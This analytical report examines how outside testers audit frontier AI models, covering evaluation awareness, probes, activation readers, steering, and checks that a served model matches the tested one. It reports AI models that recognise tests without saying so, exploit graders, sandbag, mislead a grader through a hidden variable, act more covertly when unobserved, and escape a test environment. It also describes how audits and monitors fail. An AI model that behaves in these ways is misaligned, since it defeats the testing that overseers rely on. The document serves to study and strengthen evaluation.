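A better argument for examining a model's internal states is that it can be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined probes with a tool that turns activations into text. According to Apollo, Anthropic found unverbalised awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for verbalised awareness. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of it. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats its counts of test-aware remarks as a lower bound.

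The 6.5% shouldn't be read as the share of tests in which the model "knew", because nobody can observe what a model registers internally to check the figure against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this with Opus 4.6 by changing conditions that should raise or lower awareness of being tested, and checking whether the NLA's readings changed as expected. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description at any of them referred to a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Steering the model towards or away from awareness also moved the readings in the expected direction.

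The method also failed in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. The NLA found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because it read only 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand, and these usually missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare tests or conditions.

Newer models still show the effect, at least during training. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers hidden awareness of graders. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, reports that this occurred in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk. About 6% involved actively exploiting that awareness. It was almost never visible in what the model wrote. It affected how the model presented its work rather than the code itself, which is mildly reassuring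 for a hacking test that checks whether an exploit runs, but more worrying for any test that grades the model's honesty.

### Can a tester make the test feel real?

One option for an evaluator who can't read activations is to tell the model that the situation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports on a model built to reveal hidden test awareness by printing a marker. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero, and prompts worked better than steering vectors. But researchers had trained this model to react to cues about testing. A capable model might reasonably treat an unprompted assurance that it is not being tested as a sign that it is.

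The other option is to write more realistic tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness stayed level or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. An evaluator with ordinary API access could do the same rewriting, but it would be hard to know whether it had worked without seeing the model's activations.

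This suggests that a team with white-box access could work out which tests a model recognises and fix those tests, and teams with only an API could then run the improved versions. The tests would need rechecking for each new model, but not every tester would need constant access to activations.

Steering goes further and tries to remove the model's awareness of being evaluated. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* notes that steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

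### Apollo's proposal and its critics

Apollo published its paper in May 2026 with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. It asks companies and governments to adopt three rules:

- Outside evaluators should get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations.
- If a company steers its model away from test awareness in its own safety tests, outsiders should get an interface that does the same.
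- More generally, outsiders should get whatever kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

Apollo would benefit from these rules, since it evaluates models for the large developers. The rules are less radical than the term "white-box" suggests, because only the activations and the steering interface require access to the model's internals. But Britain's AI Security Institute notes that outside testers don't always get even fine-tuning access.

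The EU's code of practice already makes a similar distinction, but one that favours the companies. Apollo points out that adequate access under the code includes activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, for a developer's own evaluators. Apollo wants the EU to issue guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art access, and the Pentagon's new assessment framework to follow the same standard.

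The proposal depends on the claim that activations are harder to disguise than text. Apollo argues that safety training can suppress what a model says while leaving the underlying representation in place. This is plausible, and the NLA results give it some support. In the British sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found that deception probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks where reading transcripts had failed. But the innocent models' odd habits, such as double negatives, also set off the probes and seemed to interfere with training new ones. The red team caused these problems without making the innocent models deceptive, so an evaluator could also mistake an unfamiliar writing style for deception.

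A probe can also miss deception. If its examples of lying are all false statements of fact, it may not respond to a model that misleads by leaving something out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that probes are typically limited to the kind of data they were trained on, though they sometimes generalise surprisingly well. The tester can't know in advance whether a probe will generalise, and the training set is likely to lack examples of the dangerous lie.

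Text descriptions don't need labels, but they contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that longer training doesn't reduce it. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These checks work for claims about the input, which a tester can read, but nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's intentions is true.

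*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much those two things can differ. In one test, a monitoring model used NLA descriptions to distinguish the true account of an activation from accounts of other activations, and it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it chose correctly only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The likely reason is that the loss function rewards details that distinguish one activation from another, and a false detail can do this as well as a true one.

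Better training may fix some of this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) replaces the standard objective with one that models the whole range of activations a description could fit. The resulting descriptions remain useful and include fewer unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports fewer false claims, but finds that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks. An agency using these tools now would have to keep revalidating them.

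Steering is hard to interpret for a different reason. If a tester suppresses test awareness and the model becomes more willing to help with misuse, the model may have been behaving well because it was being tested. Or the vector may also have weakened the model's general wariness, because suspicion of a test and suspicion of a user overlap inside the model. The Mythos Preview results, with more cooperation in misuse but little change in deception, fit either explanation. Steering can also damage the output. When Anthropic's researchers steered Opus 4.6 to end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", the steering worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Testers can compare the results with those from random vectors of the same size, which would catch general damage but not an overlap between two related concepts.

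There are few documented cases in which reading a model's internal states helped find or explain a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched, which helped Anthropic trace the problem to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the replies. During the audit of Mythos Preview, an NLA revealed a case in which the model used a forbidden macro, set a variable to indicate that it hadn't, and internally represented the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

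The first of those problems was visible in the model's answers before anyone examined its internal states. The activations helped to explain it, and the training data confirmed the explanation. An outside evaluator with activations but no training data would have had only a good hypothesis. Behaviour, specifically recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, was also the reason Anthropic gave for raising its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

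The doubts count heavily against using internal readings to certify a model as safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* agrees, saying that interpretability seems "very far" from providing the confidence this would require. The doubts count much less against using the readings to decide where to look next, because a false lead only wastes some of the tester's time and a missed one leaves the tester no worse off than before. An evaluator with only a week, however, might do better with raw text completion and a good helper model, as the agents in *AuditBench* did.

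Apollo's third rule is the best supported. Nearly all the evidence about the internals of closed frontier models comes from the companies that built them, and Anthropic produced most of the public evidence. If a company cites a figure like 6.5% to show that its tests are sound, an outsider who can only send prompts cannot reproduce it. Checking it would require the same activations, the prompts used to build the probes, and the threshold the company used to count a transcript as aware.

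## When more queries can stand in for deeper access

A company that refuses to share activations might still agree to a larger query quota. Extra queries are almost as useful as deeper access for answering some questions, but no number of them helps with others.

### Black-box testing as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Models that share the same data, procedure or architecture can still behave very differently, so an auditor can learn how a particular system behaves only from the trained model. Black-box testing, which they liken to crash-testing a car, also reveals little of the company's technology, and an auditor can reuse the same test when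 the architecture changes.

An investigation can look thorough and still fall short of this minimum. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

Cen and Alur go further and say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They are contrasting AI systems with human staff, who can behave differently when an auditor examines how they hire. That guarantee is too strong, because a language model may recognise a test and a vendor may send the tester's queries to a different system. Cen and Alur leave open how to protect an audit from manipulation, and they don't claim that black-box access is always enough. It can't reveal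 a developer's intentions, for example.

An auditor can decide how much more access it needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test of whether a model exceeds some limit. If the auditor presumes compliance, it has to find evidence that the model exceeds the limit, and the company gains by sharing as little as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply evidence that the model stays within the limit. A government buyer could choose the second presumption in its contract, which would give a vendor a reason to offer log-probabilities or activations whenever queries couldn't show that its model complies.

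### An exchange rate for access

Cen also worked with Goyal and Ho on experiments that measure what queries are worth compared with access. The auditor in these experiments is a probe, here a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can see and estimates what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues vary three resources:

- access ℓ, from outputs alone, through raw scores or log-probabilities, to the hidden layers;
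- the number of queries n;
- the number of parameters p in the probe, which stands in for the auditor's computing power.

For each combination they train probes of several designs and record the best audit quality, P(ℓ, n, p). A level curve joins all the combinations that reach the same quality c:

P(ℓ, n, p) = c

If 100 queries with log-probabilities lie on the same curve as 1,000 queries without them, access to log-probabilities is equivalent to a tenfold increase in queries. If the curve never reaches the outputs-only level, no number of queries in the tested range can replace the missing access.

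Drawing these curves requires full access to the models and knowledge of the right answers, so an agency would have to use a laboratory's results. Another method might also achieve more with the same resources. The largest probe had about 200,000 parameters and used queries fixed in advance, whereas a real evaluator could use far more computing power to run an AI agent that chooses each query based on the last answer.

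### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each and varied how biased they were. The probe used 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

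This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by outputs. If an auditor simply counts favourable decisions among m people from each group, with true rates r₁ and r₂, the standard error of the estimated gap is

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/m + r₂(1 − r₂)/m )

When both groups' rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.10 with 50 people per group and 0.01 with 5,000 per group. An agency with an ordinary account can afford the 10,000 short queries that the larger sample requires.

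The auditor still has to query the right cases. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing a language model's activations often exposed substantial bias where a standard input-output test had found little. A different way of varying the inputs then confirmed the bias, so better queries could also have found it.

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and chose substitute responses that reversed the decision but had a similar raw score, which made them hard to spot. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.

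With only the classifier's decisions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries, because a yes or no contains no trace of the input that produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The classifier's layers shrink from 32 numbers to 16 and then 8, so the first layer probably keeps details of the input that the later ones lose. More queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the decision, and only up to about 100 per classifier.

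Even with every layer, the average is only about 0.69. Careless cheating is much easier to catch, since the raw score alone detected substitutes almost perfectly when the researchers picked them only for being close to the original input. But the simulated developer always handed over real activations from the wrong input. A developer that also forged its activations would be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect forging several consistent layers to be much harder than flipping an answer.

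### Lies in four language models

The third task used four open-weight models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). Each model judged whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt either asked for the truth or told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed the instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer where it otherwise gave the right one. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

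The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

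With log-probabilities, the probe does slightly better on 1,000 transcripts than it does on 3,000 without them, so here they help about as much as tripling the data. The first hidden layer helps more than all the extra data in the experiment, since the probe does better on 100 transcripts with it than on 3,000 without it. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the four-model average by at most 0.035 at any level of access.

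The deeper layers add little, probably because each layer of a language model adds to what it receives instead of compressing it into fewer numbers, so the last layers still carry much of what the earlier ones computed. The probe also worked on less than a full layer, since Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. Sharing those numbers would disclose much less than sharing a full set of activations.

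How well more transcripts made up for shallower access varied between models. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities scored higher than 100 with a hidden layer (0.883 against 0.849). For Qwen, they scored lower (0.884 against 0.983). An access rule based on tests of Mistral would therefore give evaluators too little access to Qwen.

The experiment also understates what a good black-box auditor could do. The probe received the text as compressed word counts, which discard word order, and it had no knowledge of the world. One lie in the data describes Bishkek as a traditional Kyrgyz dish, and anyone with an encyclopaedia could catch it from the text. The hidden layer's advantage would matter more for lies that a reader can't check.

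Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on kinds of lie absent from their training data: denying knowledge of an answer or picking a wrong option after the user states a harmful purpose, and misdescribing one's own character. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong options, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

Deeper access sometimes made these results worse. On Llama's wrong options, the probe scored 0.57 with log-probabilities and 0.49 with every layer. More transcripts also lowered the average score whenever the probe used hidden layers. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, rather than a lie itself. But deeper access helped in some cases, such as Qwen's denials of knowledge, where it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87.

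A government tester would care most about these unseen kinds of lie, since a model that feigns ignorance about weapons is close to sandbagging. Neither more queries nor access to more layers fixes the problem, because the tester needs examples of such lies.

### Clinical models audited through queries

Better evidence for queries comes from two studies that used a language model as the auditor. In the first, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with brain haemorrhages and hid relationships in them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a calculation tool that exposed either a network's weights or only its predictions.

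Being able to run experiments helped GPT-6 Astra more than having the weights did. It recovered the hidden relationship in all 39 runs that had one, and did as well with access to a network's predictions as with access to its weights. One network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, and Astra identified that group in all three runs with each kind of access. When it had the weights in its prompt but no calculation tool, it became unreliable once the network had 3,457 weights.

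Liu and Yang also describe a rival study in which an auditor with few queries and no tools did worse than one reading the weights, so the result depends on a large query budget. Their own auditor did worst at repairing the biased network, the only task that requires weights.

In the second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) used records from a real stroke trial to train eight models of four types. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted error. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or treatment delay. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without being told which ones had flaws.

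It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, covering 23 of the 24 flawed models, and missed only the smallest of the reversed effects. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of those 69 runs. For the two networks that Liu and Yang also tested with weights, its simplified copy explained 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with weight access and 94.7% without it.

The auditor was much worse at recognising a clean model. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Across all runs, a program could check 1,089 of the problem reports, and 60% of those failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described effects that were real but small, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An agency would have to verify every report, which it could do with more queries.

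Liu and Yang tested large flaws on one dataset, and their prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written with the same knowledge found all 24. The models were also unusually easy to explore because they had 25 inputs and returned an exact risk score for every query. By comparison, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and a chat service may return only text.

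### Larger models and recognised tests

Queries have also done well on language models with planted problems. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an attempt to find which of 141 tasks someone had poisoned in each of 108 fine-tuned models. Comparing next-token probabilities with those of the original model ranked the right task in the top three for 66 models. Comparing attention outputs did so for 29, and comparing hidden states for 25. The internal signals ranked the right task in the top three every time only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which an agency will often lack.

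The *AuditBench* experiments suggest that query variety matters as much as the interface. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw text completion and two similar prompting tools did no better than ordinary chat when the auditing agent used them unaided. Their advantage over chat came from a helper model that wrote many different prompts for them.

All these targets were open models with problems that researchers had planted, and none had a reason to behave differently under test, as recent frontier models might. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed family the newest model did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but newer models have since overtaken it in general ability, so current models may well be better at telling tests from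 real use.

A model may recognise a test when asked but not act on that knowledge. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment on the compliance gap, the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it is not. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%. But OpenAI's o3 took covert actions nearly twice as often when researchers removed its thoughts about being evaluated.

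If a model does act on what it recognises, extra queries can't correct the result. The error in a measured rate has two parts:

error = (rate under test − rate in real use) + sampling error

More queries reduce only the sampling error. Suppose o3's two rates, 13.2% and 24.2%, were its rates under test and in real use. After 10,000 test queries, the sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate would still be 11 points too low.

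The fairness result probably carries over best to frontier models, because it depends on the arithmetic of averages rather than model size. But a frontier model might still treat people more evenly when a prompt looks like a bias test. Evaluators can partly check for this with a method from Li and colleagues, which is designed to measure how recognisable a particular test is using only API access. An agency could run it on its own tests before paying for thousands of extra queries. The method assumes that the model answers honestly when asked whether a transcript came from a test.

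## Checking that the model in service is the model that was tested

A test result describes whatever system answered the testers' queries. An agency that relies on the result six months later needs evidence that the vendor still runs that system, and answers from an ordinary account provide little such evidence.

### What can differ

A vendor can replace the tested weights with a later checkpoint, or compress them by storing each number at lower precision (quantisation). It can also keep the weights but change the system prompt, the filters, or the rules that send some requests to a smaller model. Faults in the serving software can degrade the output even when nobody intended a change.

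In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that a different version had earned the score. LMArena called the entry a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena ranked the released version around 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

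A few months later, Anthropic accidentally degraded the output of its own models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a misconfigured set of servers corrupted the output of three models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Some users got Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Anthropic has complete access to its own models but still took weeks to find the causes. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users for reports that helped.

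System prompts have caused problems too. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's Grok ran with a modified system prompt for users on the social network X. xAI representatives blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

Routing has already complicated independent tests of Fable 5, whose flagged requests go to a fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing firm, Artificial Analysis, included the fallback model's answers in its published scores, while another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI, can now record which model served each answer. The fallback model can also change. It was Opus 4.8 at launch, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. *Codex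 CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how flagged requests to GPT-5.3-Codex went to the less capable GPT-5.2, and how repeated flags could divert all of an account's requests.

Government testers often test a helpful-only version of a model or have its filters switched off. The public service then differs from the tested system by design, so a check that the two match should fail. The testers therefore also need to record how the release version behaves with its normal prompt and filters, for later comparison.

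### Comparing answers

The simplest check is to ask a question again and see whether the success rate has moved. Suppose the tested model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and a replacement would manage 50%. For an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

samples from each model. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%, through the normal distribution. If the vendor sends only a tenth of requests to the replacement, the success rate falls from 60% to 59%, and the tester needs about 38,000 samples from each.

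Marking answers right or wrong throws away most of the information in them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole texts instead. The tester puts the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model, P, and to the service, Q, and estimates the maximum mean discrepancy between their answers:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from P, z and z′ are two answers from Q, and E is the average. The function k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions where both answers have the same token.

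For example, suppose two answers from P agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from Q at 14, and one answer from each at 10. The discrepancy is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If P and Q were the same model, all three averages would be equal and the discrepancy would be zero. To check whether a discrepancy of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

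With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them served something measurably different from the weights Meta had published, and some were further from those weights than an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. The result is now only history as far as those providers are concerned, but it established that a buyer can't assume a model's name settles what is running. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed, as the paper discloses.)

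The test is much weaker when the vendor substitutes only some of the answers. If a share ρ of requests goes to a substitute model R, the service's answers are a mixture of P and R, and the discrepancy shrinks with the square of that share:

MMD(P, Q) = ρ² · MMD(P, R)

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed Llama model into those of the original. When 20% of the answers are substituted, the signal is only 4% as strong as when all of them are, and the test flagged this mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service by mistake.

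Honest providers also use different temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen), default prompts and repetition penalties, and they rarely document these settings. A test strict enough to catch a substituted model may therefore wrongly flag honest providers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems by scoring each answer separately. The auditor runs the claimed model over the answer and records each token's surprisal, s = −log p, which is high when the model considers the token unlikely. The auditor then subtracts the surprisal H that the model's own choices would have on average at that point, and divides by the expected spread:

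z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²)

Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Twenty strange answers among 200 barely change the average, but they can stand out in this count.

With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. In the settings where the researchers compared methods, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ever detected the main substitutes.

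The new method did worst at detecting an older release of the Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. It never caught the older release at 10% substitution and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. This is a serious gap for governments, since a vendor would most plausibly substitute an older or cheaper model from the same family.

Some services return too little text for these methods. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to an agent's choice of tools, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning.

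### Watching for drift

If the service returns log-probabilities, a much cheaper check is available. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter, "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, because the service processes each request alongside others and on different chips. The tester therefore repeats the request, averages the log-probability of each token i in an earlier period (aᵢ) and a later one (bᵢ), and computes

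S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

over the n tokens that appeared. A shuffling test again shows whether chance could explain the difference.

In experiments on small open models, this method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Fine-tuning through a small adapter was much harder to detect, because one step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

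Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, so the 37 changes are still only suspected.

This approach suits governments well because it doesn't require the weights. The tester records a baseline on the day of the test and compares later responses with it. A new model or just new chips could trigger an alert, so an alert is a reason to ask the vendor questions or repeat some tests. The main obstacle is that most services don't return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large reseller, returned them, and Cai and colleagues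 listed Anthropic among the vendors that offered none in March 2025. A vendor can also make the check more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, for reasons Chauvin and colleagues don't give.

### The reference and the disguise

All these tests need a trustworthy reference to compare the service with. If the model is open-weight, the agency can download a copy to use as the reference. If the model is closed, the vendor holds the only copy, so an outside tester can show that the service has changed since a baseline was recorded, but not that the baseline came from the right weights. The tester can at least compare the testing account with an ordinary one, if both are supposed to run the same version.

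The vendor may also recognise test queries and send them to the genuine model while other customers get a cheaper one. A program can easily spot questions from a public benchmark, or a lone "x" sent every hour. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software check available to users works reliably against a determined vendor. An agency can make recognition harder by using prompts that resemble its staff's real work, sent from ordinary accounts at irregular times. Chauvin and colleagues argue that treating test queries differently risks creating visible inconsistencies, and that discovery would hurt a vendor more than an undisclosed update would. The risk of discovery might well deter a large company, but it probably wouldn't deter a rogue employee.

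The documented cases are mostly accidents, cost-cutting by resellers, and switches disclosed by the vendor. Cheap outside monitoring is a reasonable defence against these, but an agency that must rule out deliberate deception needs the vendor's help.

### Commitments and attestation

The vendor can start by committing to the weights W. While the government is testing the model, the vendor publishes

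c = H(W, r)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, and r is a secret random number. Changing a single weight changes c completely, nobody can feasibly find other weights that produce the same c, and c reveals nothing useful about W. But the commitment doesn't show that the testers' queries reached W, or that the public's queries do. It only stops the vendor from later presenting different weights as the ones it committed to.

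Hardware attestation can connect the commitment to a running machine. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how it works:

1. The processor hashes the code and data that a secure enclave loads. (An enclave is a hardware-protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.)
2. The tester sends a new random number, so that the vendor can't replay an old report.
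3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The tester checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with the approved one.

The testers need such a report during the test as well as afterwards, or the vendor could test one model and commit to another.

The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. The protection cut tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The slowdown might be different for a frontier model spread over many chips. A vendor also needs hardware that supports the protection everywhere it serves the model. In 2025 Anthropic served Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and each platform would probably need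 its own approved hash.

Attestation moves the agency's trust from the vendor to the chip's manufacturer, and to whoever examined the software behind the approved hash. It also describes one machine. Unless the enclave signs each answer, as Bicakci proposes for decisions on grants, a vendor could show the agency an attested machine and send its queries to another. (Enclaves can also keep a test and a model secret from each other, which is a separate use.)

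### Recomputing answers

Someone who holds the weights can check an answer by running the model again, but they should not expect an exact match. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and the order depends on what else the chip is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests with random sampling turned off.

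Karvonen and colleagues get round this by having the service and the checker share the seed of the random number generator. With a common sampling method, the service picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise generated from the seed. The checker repeats the calculation. If it arrives at token a and the service returned token b, the gap is

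δ = (ℓₐ + T · gₐ) − (ℓ_b + T · g_b)

The gap is zero when both pick the same token, which happened over 98% of the time for honest services. Rounding produces occasional small gaps, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones. In the experiments, about 300 tokens were enough to detect compression to four bits almost perfectly. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the smallest were hard to detect in one model when the honest services used a mix of chips.

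The checker has to copy the vendor's sampling method exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that this includes techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to verify. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how to make a service's output repeatable, which would allow a stricter comparison.

Recomputation also deals with the problem of recognisable queries, because the agency can choose which answers to check at random from its own records after the vendor has produced them. If the checker can recognise every substituted answer it examines, checking 300 answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one when 1% of answers come from a substitute model.

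The agency can't do this alone with a closed model, because the method needs the weights, but the agency doesn't need its own copy. The vendor could load the committed weights onto one attested machine and let the agency send it the chosen answers, which would be much easier than attesting every machine in the service. The vendor would still have to supply the seeds and the complete input for each answer, including the system prompt.

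### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor computes a mathematical certificate showing that the committed weights produced a particular output from a particular input. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

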